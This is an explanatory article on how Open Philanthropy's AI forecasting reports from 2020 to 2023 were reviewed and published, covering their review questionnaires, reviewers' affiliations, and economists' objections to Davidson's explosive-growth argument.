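# How Open Philanthropy's AI forecasting reports were reviewed and published

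## What were Open Philanthropy's AI forecasting reports, and how were they published?

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff published long reports on when advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might change the economy and whether it might end in catastrophe. The organisation grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

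Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that a grantmaker would want to forecast AI's effect on society because the case for spending money on AI's risks is stronger the larger that effect is and the sooner it comes. Staff studied such questions in a project called "Worldview Investigations", which examined the beliefs that informed the organisation's grants.

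The reports built on an earlier estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes that number as very bold for its time and includes it among early views that now look "accurate or even conservative". In 2020, though, it was still one person's estimate, supported by a fairly short argument, and the reports were an attempt to examine the question in more depth.

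### The seven reports

In the first report, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) asked what gross world product (GWP, the world economy's yearly output) since 10,000 BCE implies about future growth. Without random shocks and depreciation, the model's growth rate is $sy^B$, where $y$ is output. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55. Any value above zero makes output reach infinity in finite time, and the median year for this was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but took the result as a hint that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

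In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (September 2020), Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, estimated how many basic arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He concluded that $10^{15}$ is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed.

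Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors builds on that work. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. The draft gives transformative AI a probability of about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. "Transformative" here means that AI drives growth in gross world product to about 20 to 30% a year.

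*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, March 2021) estimates how likely artificial general intelligence is by a given date, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. The estimate sets aside nearly everything people know about AI except how long and how hard they have tried to build it since 1956, and that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020. It also draws on comparisons with other ambitious technologies. Davidson puts the probability at about 8% by 2036 (with anything from 1% to 18% defensible) and about 20% by 2100.

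Three months later, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether economics rules all this out and concluded that it does not. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth (more than 30% a year) beginning before 2100 at about 30%, but added that on a different day the estimate might have been 15% or 60%. The accompanying blog post gives the chance only as "at least 10%".

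Carlsmith's second report, public since April 2021, estimates the probability that AI systems which seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to reach about 5%, then raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

The last report, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), is about how long it will take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%, according to Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of its staff's main writings on AI. The wiki entry *Open Philanthropy* gives Davidson's answer as about three years, though it refers more loosely to shares of the economy instead of cognitive tasks.

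The reports lean on one another, and this matters for judging how well reviewers could check them. In the explosive growth report, Davidson needed the probability that by 2080 an AI could do any job a top human worker can do remotely. The calculation gives a weight of 0.7 to Cotra's framework, 0.15 to a survey of experts and 0.15 to the semi-informative priors report:

$$0.7 \times 50\% + 0.15 \times 45\% + 0.15 \times 15\% \approx 44\%$$

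(The 50% is Davidson's own reading of Cotra's framework; Cotra's best guess for 2080 was about 70%.) So most of an important input to a finished report came from a draft whose numbers, Cotra warned, were "very much in flux". An economist who checked every line of Davidson's growth theory would not have tested that part.

### Peer review, open review and preprints

None of the reports went through a journal before release. Peer review in the ordinary sense is the assessment of a manuscript by experts whom a journal or conference editor chooses, and whose reports inform the decision to publish. Customs vary by field, but it usually goes like this:

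1. The author submits the manuscript. This hands the work to someone other than the author and the author's employer, and it fixes a version for everyone to discuss.
2. An editor reads it, turns away what is plainly unsuitable and picks reviewers, often two or three. Authors may be able to suggest names, but the choice belongs to the editor, so that authors cannot appoint their own judges and so that the judges know the subject.
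3. The reviewers write reports. These advise the editor on whether the work is sound and worth publishing, and tell the author what to fix. Many journals keep reviewers' names from the author, so that a junior researcher can be blunt about a senior one.
4. The author revises, usually with a letter that answers the reports point by point. The purpose is to make criticism change the text, or at least to force the author to say why it should not.
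5. The editor decides to accept the paper, reject it or ask for another round. Because of this step the reports are more than advice: an author who ignores a serious objection may not get published, at least not there.

Whether or not they achieve these aims, the steps all give somebody outside the author's institution a veto.

In open review, the journal publishes the reviewers' reports, often with their names and the author's replies. The editor still chooses the reviewers and decides whether to publish. Readers can see the objections and judge whether the author met them, which only the editor can do in closed review. A drawback is that some reviewers will be more careful about what they put their names to.

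A preprint is a manuscript that its author posts publicly before any journal has accepted it, or without ever submitting it to one. Researchers post preprints to share work quickly and get comments. Servers such as arXiv do some screening, but nobody there vouches for the argument. Readers can't tell from a paper's presence on arXiv whether it had excellent reviewers or none.

Open Philanthropy commissioned written reviews of its reports from experts and published many of them, as an open-review journal would. It also released public drafts, which work much like preprints. The author's employer both arranged the reviews and published the report, with no outside organisation in either role.

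### What came out with each report

How the reports were reviewed and published varied a good deal. In the table, "not found" means that the item does not appear on the report's own page, though it may still exist elsewhere.

| Report | Draft or finished | Outside reviewers named | Comments published | Author's replies published | Reviewers' probabilities published | Spreadsheet or code | Later academic publication |
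|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, long-run growth (2020) | public draft | yes | not found | not found | not found | data and code | arXiv preprint; journal version not found |
| Carlsmith, brain computation (2020) | finished | some; six others unnamed | notes of expert conversations only | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Cotra, biological anchors (2020) | public draft | none in the announcement | none in the announcement | none in the announcement | none in the announcement | Python model | not found |
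| Davidson, semi-informative priors (2021) | finished | yes | yes | yes | in the reviews, if at all | interactive tool | not found |
| Davidson, explosive growth (2021) | finished | yes | yes, where reviewers agreed | yes, to some | in the reviews, if at all | code | not found |
| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI (2021) | public draft | yes | yes, separately | yes | yes | not found | arXiv preprint; shorter essay (2023) |
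| Davidson, takeoff speeds (2023) | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |

The drafts differed in how finished they were. Roodman's was a complete technical paper with an invitation to comment. In the accompanying blog post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman linked the data, the code and a notebook by Davidson that lets a reader refit the model in Python. The paper reached arXiv only in May 2026, still dated June 2020. Cotra's draft was much less settled. She released it as a shared folder, said that she had not yet worked in all the feedback she had received, warned of possible errors and asked people not to share its key graphs on social media. The request was unusual for a public document and showed that she had limited trust in the numbers.

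For the brain report, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and published notes of conversations with them, with their approval. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, for instance, summarises exchanges from autumn 2019 to spring 2020 with Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Readers can use such notes to trace a claim to the expert who made it, but the notes informed the report and don't evaluate it. Several people also commented on drafts, including six neuroscientists whom Carlsmith does not name, and the report's page does not record what they thought.

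Carlsmith openly acknowledged that the report's method departs from academic practice. The report gives weight to experts' intuitions and to factual claims that Carlsmith had not checked independently. Its literature reviews are not comprehensive, it uses unpublished papers that seemed credible, and its conclusions come from what Carlsmith calls "my own subjective synthesis". A journal reviewer might well have objected to each of these choices. Carlsmith defends them by saying that the organisation had to make decisions before conclusive evidence existed.

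Davidson's two 2021 reports come closest to open review. For the semi-informative priors report, Davidson linked reviews by three academics and appended responses to them. The reviewing took place before release, and Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) is dated 9 December 2020, more than three months before the report came out. Tom Adamczewski vetted the calculations and built a tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions, which is useful because Davidson concedes that the inputs are highly subjective. For the explosive growth report, Harry Mallinson reviewed the code.

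Open Philanthropy linked to a review of the explosive growth report only if the reviewer gave permission, so the published reviews may not be representative. Davidson also notes that the report changed significantly after some reviewers wrote their reviews. An objection in a linked review may therefore concern a passage that no longer exists, and a reader who has only the final version cannot easily tell whether Davidson fixed a problem or the reviewer misread the report.

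For the power-seeking report, Open Philanthropy also published reviewers' own probabilities next to their comments. Readers could then see how far each reviewer's estimate was from Carlsmith's, which is hard to work out from a list of objections.

### Whose views the reports give

Several authors wrote that they were speaking for themselves. Roodman's paper includes the usual academic statement that the author alone is responsible for its views. Carlsmith wrote that the power-seeking draft gave personal views, which were "rough" and "unstable", and not the institution's. Cotra wrote that her conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", and the word *yet* suggests that such a view might follow. But in its 2024 list, Open Philanthropy stated that it had no institutional view on AI, and that its program staff and its grantees often disagreed.

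In practice, the author's views and Open Philanthropy's are less separate than the disclaimers suggest. In the blog post on explosive growth, Davidson uses "I" when giving probabilities, but writes "we think it's plausible" that sufficiently capable AI will arrive this century, and says that the research informs the organisation's thinking about how much priority to give AI risk. A forecast can guide grants without being adopted as policy. The disclaimer does make the author responsible for answering reviewers, so Davidson, not Open Philanthropy, had to reply to an economist who thought 30% was far too high.

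## Who reviewed the reports, and what were they asked?

Open Philanthropy consulted outsiders differently for each report. For the brain computation report, Carlsmith mostly interviewed experts, in 2019 and 2020. Davidson sent academics a draft and a list of questions. The reviewers of the power-seeking report also put probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. The published reviews don't include the invitations, so the first contact with reviewers is the least documented step.

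### The brain report's conversations

Carlsmith names 33 outside experts who talked with him, 25 in neuroscience and eight in other fields. He also thanks three of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Adam Marblestone. Amodei had prompted the report by suggesting some of its arguments.

The published notes follow a standard form. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao* names the participants (Cao, then an assistant professor of philosophy at Stanford, and Carlsmith), states that Open Philanthropy compiled the notes, and paraphrases Cao's main points by topic rather than providing a transcript. The conversation took place on 7 August 2019, thirteen months before the report came out.

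Some consultations went on much longer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone made his points in conversation and writing at various times during 2019 and 2020, and also read a draft. The list of participants gives only his post at Google DeepMind, and the corresponding notes for Christiano list him only as a researcher at OpenAI. Only the report's acknowledgements mention that both men advised the organisation.

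Carlsmith cited his conversations with experts much as an academic cites papers, with endnotes showing which expert held which view. One question was whether glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, add much to the computation that a machine would have to match. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording thought they would about double it, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, did not think glia were important to the brain's computation at all. Carlsmith considered these opinions alongside published cell counts and energy measurements, and concluded that glia probably play some role but need not raise the estimate by much.

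Carlsmith admits that the way he chose the experts is a weaker point. He did not try to get a representative sample. His selection depended on people's relevant expertise, their willingness to talk, recommendations from other interviewees and professional connections to the project, which were sometimes indirect. He thought that these effects plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates of the computation required. This bias would carry over into Cotra's forecast, where a lower requirement means an earlier date for transformative AI.

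Seven named people commented on early drafts or parts of them, and Carlsmith had already consulted six of the seven. The six unnamed neuroscientists who read a later draft may have had no earlier involvement with the report.

### The questionnaire for the semi-informative priors report

By late 2020 Open Philanthropy was asking reviewers for something closer to a referee's report. Reviewers of the semi-informative priors report read a nearly final draft, which put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 at 7%, with a range of 1% to 17%. The published version put it at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

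In the questionnaire, reviewers first summarised the report's main claims and arguments, which would show the author whether they had understood it. They then said whether the central question made sense, what the report's main contributions were, whether a different estimate would be more appropriate, which considerations were missing and whether the report dealt convincingly with those it included. They could also suggest improvements to the presentation.

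Open Philanthropy asked reviewers whether any major issues needed attention "before we publish this report". This is the closest of its questions to what a journal editor asks a referee, although the wording assumes that the report will be published. A reviewer could answer that the report was not fit to publish, but the questionnaire didn't offer that option, and there was no editor to decide the matter.

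A second part listed four specific claims or choices and invited major disagreements:

- the inputs that most affect the result, with a table of the probabilities they produce;
- the inputs that matter less;
- the choice of probability distribution;
- the decision to combine several ways of updating on past failure into one weighted estimate.

Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it had put the claims in a form meant to bring out disagreement. With specific claims instead of an open question, each objection applies to a particular step, so a reader can see what would change if the reviewer were right.

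In one published review, Davidson's response follows the reviewer's answers, and the reviewer does not reply again. Davidson also marked two of the reviewer's queries to show that he had edited the passages they referred to for clarity.

### The questionnaire for the explosive growth report

The explosive growth report had a different questionnaire, written for economists. One reviewer's document preserves these items:

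1. **General impressions.** What were the reviewer's main thoughts?
2. **Missing considerations.** Did the report cover the main considerations bearing on the question and, if not, what was missing? One economist put both of his principal objections here.
3. **Reasons to expect explosive growth.** The questionnaire summarised Davidson's three arguments: models that fit the acceleration of growth over the long run, ordinary growth models in which AI replaces labour, and the fact that growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands. Were these good reasons, were there others, and would the reviewer divide them up differently? The item also asked about the proposed driver, "increasing returns to output-bottlenecked inputs". These are inputs whose supply depends on output, as the number of machines does when people invest in more of them. Returns are increasing if doubling such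 inputs more than doubles output.
4. **Explosive growth, given AGI.** Would the reviewer expect explosive growth if AI systems could replace humans in all tasks, and with what "(unavoidably speculative)" probability?
5. **Knife-edge conditions.** A growth model has a knife-edge condition if it produces steady exponential growth only when some quantity takes one exact value. Davidson thought it hard to find models without one, and took this as a reason to doubt that growth would stay exponential for the rest of the century. Did the reviewer agree?
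6. **Framing.** Did it make sense to ask about growth of at least 30% a year by 2100?
7. **Other comments**, on the report or on the process as a whole.
8. **Permissions.** Could Open Philanthropy publish the answers alongside the report? Could it publish the reviewer's name with them?

Asking for the conditional probability in the fourth item was a good idea, because Davidson's own estimate relied on one. In the blog post on the report, he reached "at least 10%" roughly by multiplying a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough by a probability of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does.

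$$0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.1$$

An economist has no special knowledge of the first number but may know a good deal about the second. Open Philanthropy asked only about the second, which kept doubts about AI timelines separate from doubts about growth theory. However, no question asked for the overall probability by 2100, so the answers cannot be compared directly with Davidson's headline figure.

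The topics lean somewhat towards Davidson's case. Reviewers were given a heading for reasons to expect explosive growth and another for a theoretical weakness in the standard forecast, but none for reasons against explosive growth, although the report has a long appendix of objections. Reviewers with objections had to raise them under the general headings. At least one did so at length, but a less forthcoming reviewer might not have.

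The two permission questions let a reviewer agree to publication without being named. They were in the same document as the other questions, so reviewers could know while writing that their answers might become public. The published questionnaire for the semi-informative priors report has no permission question, so Open Philanthropy must have settled the matter some other way.

### Replies and reviews in other forms

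Davidson followed up the economist's answers by email. The published exchange has seven messages from Davidson and seven answers, covering the framing, consumer demand, and the difference between output and productivity. Davidson restated the argument to check that he had understood it, said when he was still confused, and offered counterexamples. The economist conceded some points and suggested a new opening for the report. Davidson had already edited the abstract in response to the complaint about framing. The economist wrote the last message on each of the three topics. Journal referees rarely get to argue with an author this directly, because the two normally communicate through the editor.

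Davidson grouped the emails by topic to make them easier to follow, so the published document doesn't show the exchange exactly as it happened. Someone evidently moved the answer on framing, which comes near the end of the questionnaire even though the economist refers to it in an earlier answer as something already argued. The change looks harmless, but it means the order of the published answers isn't reliable.

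Not every reviewer kept to a form. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* begins as an essay on how a mathematical paper should present its assumptions. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opened *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* with an overall assessment in continuous prose, which he and Davidson then discussed. Another economist sent a long email that did not use the headings, and another wrote general comments before answering the specific questions. A reviewer of the later takeoff speeds report mentions also leaving comments in the draft's margins. This freedom probably produced better comments, since people wrote about what interested them. It also means that an economist who gave no probability may simply have ignored the question.

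### The probability survey for the power-seeking report

Open Philanthropy made numerical estimates central to its review of the power-seeking report. Carlsmith put his replies in blue next to the reviewers' written comments, and a table listed each reviewer's probabilities and key objections. The table used short labels for the questions, and one reader asked for the exact wording, guessing that "timelines" referred to 2070.

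Open Philanthropy kept adding reviews after the draft became public in April 2021. It published Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 it added reviews and forecasts by 21 superforecasters, people whom the forecasting company Good Judgment had selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Good Judgment recruited them with Open Philanthropy's funding. Their survey was very similar to the earlier one but had an extra question about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the alleged error of underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into many steps and giving each too moderate a probability.

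### Hours and pay

Very little is known about how much work the reviewers did. One growth reviewer reported spending about seven hours reading the report and some background material, thinking about it and writing the email. The print version of the report is 95 pages long, though Davidson estimates the main part at about 30. Seven hours is enough to read the main part carefully and think about it, but hardly enough to check the derivations in the appendices as well. Other reviewers may have spent more or less time.

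There is no record of whether the reviewers were paid. The authors thank them in the acknowledgements without mentioning fees, and the reviews don't make it clear either. Records show that Open Philanthropy funded Good Judgment, but not what individual superforecasters received.

### The reviewers' affiliations

The table counts the named reviewers of four reports by their positions at the time. A person can appear in several columns, so the rows may add up to more than the total.

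| Report | Named reviewers | University | AI company | Open Philanthropy staff, adviser or grantee | AI safety or effective altruism organisation | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation (draft readers) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Semi-informative priors | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explosive growth | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Power-seeking AI | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

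Some reviewers are hard to classify. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute were both part of Oxford University, had close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and received money from Open Philanthropy. Their staff and research students therefore count in three columns. People more loosely affiliated with either institute, such as Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, do not count as university academics. Neel Nanda counts under AI companies because he had recently joined Anthropic when the reviews came out. Lifland, a forecaster, counts under effective altruism because no other column fits him better. The grantee figures are minimums, since they leave out research grants to individual professors. The table also omits the superforecasters and anyone whose name Open Philanthropy withheld.

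The count for Davidson's two reports includes everyone he thanked for reviewing a draft. For the growth report, it also includes the four economists he thanked for "helpful comments". One of them, Jones, wrote a full review, so the wording of the acknowledgements is a poor guide to how much each person did.

The "University" column groups together very different reviewers. Six of the ten growth reviewers were academic economists with no post at either Oxford institute. Of the ten named power-seeking reviewers, only Levinstein and David Wallace, both philosophers, were academics outside those institutes. When the power-seeking reviews appeared, one reader was surprised at the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers.

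Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute reviewed three of the four reports. Shulman and Phil Trammell reviewed both of Davidson's, and Wallace commented on a draft of the brain report before reviewing the one on power-seeking. David Roodman reviewed the growth report, a good part of which assesses his own model. He was well placed to catch mistakes about the model, but he was also a colleague with a stake in the assessment.

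### What the public cannot see

Davidson says three academics reviewed the semi-informative priors report, but he thanks four people for reviewing the full text: Alan Hájek, Jeremy Strasser, Robin Hanson and Joseph Halpern. A joint review would explain the difference. He also thanks four others for in-depth reviews of earlier drafts and another 16 for comments and suggestions. The linked reviews cover at most four of these 24 people. The comments on earlier drafts may be more interesting, because an author can still change the whole approach at that stage, but readers can't find out what those reviewers persuaded Davidson to drop.

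Two of the twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy published for the power-seeking report in its original format are anonymous. Open Philanthropy describes one reviewer as a software engineer on an AI research team and the other as an academic computer scientist. Readers can assess their arguments but cannot verify their expertise or check for ties to Open Philanthropy. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist who works on AI, declined to let the review appear in that format. The table of probabilities has no entry for this reviewer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the missing estimate was higher or lower than Carlsmith's.

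## What did economists say about the explosive growth report?

Davidson's argument is based on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because people could invest output in building more AI systems. Davidson therefore concluded that there is at least a 10% chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century.

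Much of the disagreement with economists concerns one step in an appendix, where Davidson estimates the chance of explosive growth if AI robots can replace human workers at lower cost. He gave an 80% probability that such robots would tend to produce explosive growth and a 75% probability that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it, or about 60% overall. The economists wrote mostly about bottlenecks, which Davidson admitted he had researched very little.

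Eight reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to link to their reviews. In the report, Davidson lists four of them, including Jones and the University of Houston economist Dietrich Vollrath, as having read the final version. Davidson later agreed that two of his reviewers thought explosive growth much less likely than he did.

### Past growth as a guide

In the data Davidson used, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson argued that since growth has risen tenfold before, nobody should rule out another tenfold rise, to 30%.

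Jones accepted that growth had accelerated a great deal but thought the ratio of later to earlier growth rates was a poor way to measure it, because nobody knows the early rates well. If growth was 0.1% before it reached 3%, it rose thirtyfold. If it was zero, it rose infinitely, and any future rate would seem to have a precedent. The difference between the rates depends much less on the starting rate, since growth rose by about three percentage points in either case. So history gives good evidence that growth can rise by three points, but no evidence that it can rise by 27.

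Jones also calculated that with 30% annual growth, income would double about every two and a half years and, by his rounding, be 1,000 times higher after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). American income per person today is about 100 times the level at which people starve, so 25 years of such growth would multiply income by more than all of human history has.

Davidson replied with an imaginary debate set in 1600. One economist says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so 3% is possible. Another objects that the ratio is unreliable and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The second economist sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth because it sounds crazy, which is all Davidson intended, but he chose the date with hindsight. He also proposed counting only growth rates that societies had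 sustained through several doublings of output, so that nobody could inflate the ratio by starting from zero. That would help more if the early figures were reliable, but Davidson concedes elsewhere in the report that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

Davidson told Jones that he was now less inclined to rely on the tenfold argument. He also pointed out that until about 1500, better technology mostly supported a larger population and did little to make people richer, so ten years of 30% annual growth would resemble the last century's progress more than all of history's. Jones agreed that he might have overstated his comparison with all of history.

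Other reviewers were also wary of extrapolation. Vollrath noted that his daughter tripled in weight in her first year, and that at that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Anton Korinek wrote in *Comments on GWP Growth* that extrapolating the size of organisms from the first cells to the dinosaurs would lead us to expect creatures tall enough to grasp the moon by now. These analogies weaken the case for extrapolating the historical trend more than they weaken Davidson's main argument, since he had already said that the trend should not be trusted unless AI can replace workers.

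### Tasks that are hard to improve

Jones's main objection was that the economy depends on what people are bad at producing. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Such productivity has little effect on the economy because corn has become cheap. Agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Computing has improved even faster, with calculations per dollar rising by more than 30% a year, but overall growth has if anything slowed. People spend a growing share of their income on things that improve slowly, such as getting across town or having a broken limb set. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

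Davidson had already addressed this argument in the report, which discusses at length a 2017 paper that Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones. In that paper, a single essential task that nobody can automate eventually holds back growth. Davidson answers that people might automate every essential task or reorganise work to avoid the ones they can't, and that growth could be very fast for a while even if they do neither.

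In the review Jones added that automating everything might still not be enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but having more of them doesn't get anyone to work faster and may cause more traffic jams. Large gains in transport would require inventing much faster vehicles. AI might help with that, but research needs experiments as well as theories, and experiments take time. If an AI's theory could only be tested with a collider bigger than the Large Hadron Collider, that collider would have to be built first.

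Davidson responded by listing things that AI could improve without new infrastructure. An AI that learned as well as the best humans could become an expert in medicine, law, teaching or business advice, and people could run as many copies as they liked. It could also guide plumbers and factory workers in real time. He accepted that these services would eventually become a small part of the economy, but thought output could rise a great deal first. Jones didn't see why there would be any delay, since prices would have to fall as the quantity rose for the extra services to sell.

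But Davidson's argument depends on the total gain being large before the remaining tasks hold the economy back, and doesn't really require a delay. The two of them did estimate that gain.

### A fourfold rise or 50%?

Jones mentioned a calculation he had recently made for another paper. If AI did half of the tasks in the economy and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50% with "the usual bottleneck parameter". Davidson repeated the calculation with a value he understood to be standard and found that output quadrupled.

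The usual formula for such a problem combines the amount $a$ of one half of the tasks with the amount $b$ of the other half:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}a^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}b^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how well one kind of task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution instead, which is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative, $\sigma$ is below 1 and both kinds of task are essential. Start with $a = b = 1$, so that output is also 1, and let $a$ grow without limit. Because $\rho$ is negative, $a^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

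$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}$$

With Davidson's $\rho = -1/2$ (an elasticity of 2/3), output rises to $2^2 = 4$. Jones did not state his value, but to get 1.5 from this formula, $-1/\rho$ has to be about 0.585, so $\rho$ is about −1.7 and the elasticity about 0.37. If both men used the formula, their arithmetic was correct and they disagreed about $\rho$, with each thinking his own value was the normal one.

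The choice strongly affects the report's conclusion. In his appendix, Davidson defines explosive growth as a period of more than ten years, and ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by almost 14. If AI takes over a share $f$ of tasks instead of half, the formula becomes $(1-f)^{1/\rho}$, which we can use to calculate the share needed for that increase. The middle row of the table is a value between the two.

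| Elasticity | $\rho$ | Output after automating half of tasks | Years of 30% growth this allows | Share of tasks needed for ten years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Davidson) | −0.5 | 4 times | 5.3 | 73% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2.6 | 93% |
| 0.37 (implied by Jones's figure) | −1.7 | 1.5 times | 1.5 | 99% |

Automating half of the economy would not produce explosive growth with either Davidson's or Jones's elasticity of substitution between tasks. But with Davidson's, growth could be explosive even if AI couldn't do a good many tasks, while with Jones's, AI would have to do almost all of them. The calculation is crude because it ignores ordinary progress in the remaining tasks and the extra output from people who could move into them after losing their jobs to AI. Still, economists could narrow this disagreement with evidence about how easily tasks substitute for one another,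 unlike most disagreements about explosive growth.

The published exchange ends with the message containing Davidson's calculation, so readers don't find out where Jones's parameter came from or whether Jones accepted the correction. Davidson added in the same message that AIs might not stay confined to the same half of the economy and could turn to something that people still valued highly, such as research into living for a thousand years.

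### Resistance and poor countries

Jones expected resistance from people with something to lose, such as pilots whose skills would become worthless and airlines whose aircraft would lose their value. Governments already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth. Jones also noted that most people live in countries that fail to use existing technology, often because of bad government.

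Davidson thought professionals might keep their legal role while AIs did most of the work, with a qualified human giving formal approval. Places with looser rules would then prosper, and others would copy them. Jones expected doctors and lawyers to try to stop the change, and thought that if the law still required a human for part of the job, that part would become the bottleneck. Jones also thought governments, which employ a lot of people, were unlikely to replace nearly all of them with AI in the short run.

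In the end Davidson granted that resistance could delay explosive growth significantly, but not that it could prevent it for good. He argued that if one region let AI and robots automate its economy, the others would follow or that region would come to dominate world output. This seems right, but the report's forecast is for explosive growth by 2100, so a long enough delay would make it wrong even if explosive growth came later. The report's calculation allows only 20 years between the arrival of sufficiently capable AI and the end of the century, though Davidson thought this was cautious and that the change would take years, not decades.

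Davidson also suggested that much of the growth could come from poorer people catching up. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. If everyone consumed that much, output per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones replied that this was a different theory, since economists who write about AI and growth study the technological frontier. Poor countries are poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, Jones said, and nobody had explained how AI would fix those.

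Davidson accepted this, but pointed out that skills matter too, since highly skilled migrants to poor countries earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones. Jones conceded that if AI somehow solved the problems of development, faster growth would be more achievable.

### Why output might not follow productivity

The lowest estimate is in an unsigned questionnaire. It is evidently Vollrath's, since he is on Davidson's list and a commenter who later quoted it credited it to him. Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth given AGI at "Like 0% low" for output and about 20% for productivity, meaning output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs. Davidson's figure for output was about 60%. Replacing it with zero lowers his overall estimate of explosive growth by 2100 from about 30% to about 1%, which is the chance he gave to explosive growth from some other cause.

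Vollrath thought Davidson had one strong argument, that AI could do research. If the number of human researchers can grow by only 2% a year but the number of AI researchers grows by 20%, productivity growth might rise about tenfold, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. He doubted that output would rise with productivity, for two reasons.

People might work less as their pay rises. Suppose that productivity rises by 30% a year and only a third of this reaches wages. Pay then doubles about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 earns four times as much at 35 and can retire. Vollrath noted that if people cut their labour and capital by 30% as productivity rises by 30%, output won't grow, though a cut of 23% would be enough. This could plausibly slow growth, but it is less plausible that it would cancel it, because people would have to make the 23% cut every year. After ten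 years they would be using about 7% of the labour and capital they began with.

Vollrath raised a consumer-side version of Jones's objection, that spending might shift towards products that improve slowly. He imagined productivity growing by 50% a year for one product and 10% for another. If people spend equally on both, overall growth is 30%. But the first product keeps getting cheaper, and people want only so much of it. As Vollrath put it, nobody accumulates ten or twelve refrigerators. Once the first product accounts for only a tenth of their spending, overall growth is down to 14%, and it keeps falling towards 10%. He thought the argument could fail if AI improved every product quickly, if products were better substitutes for one another than they seem, or if AI kept inventing new kinds of product.

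In the emails that followed, Davidson found more exceptions and Vollrath accepted most of them:

- The average person in the world earned about a sixth of the American average, so billions of people could buy much more before they had enough. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument, though he thought that at 30% a year everyone would soon be rich. (A sixfold rise takes less than seven years.)
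- Countries competing for power might spend more on weapons as weapons got cheaper. Vollrath agreed that demand would then work in Davidson's favour.
- People might always want better health. Vollrath agreed that they could go on building robots for medical research long after they had enough butlers.

They also discussed whether people could stop working without reducing output if AI-controlled robots did the work. Output would then depend only on technology and the stock of capital. Vollrath said this was probably right eventually, but that people might choose to own less capital: "How many robot servants can one family use?"

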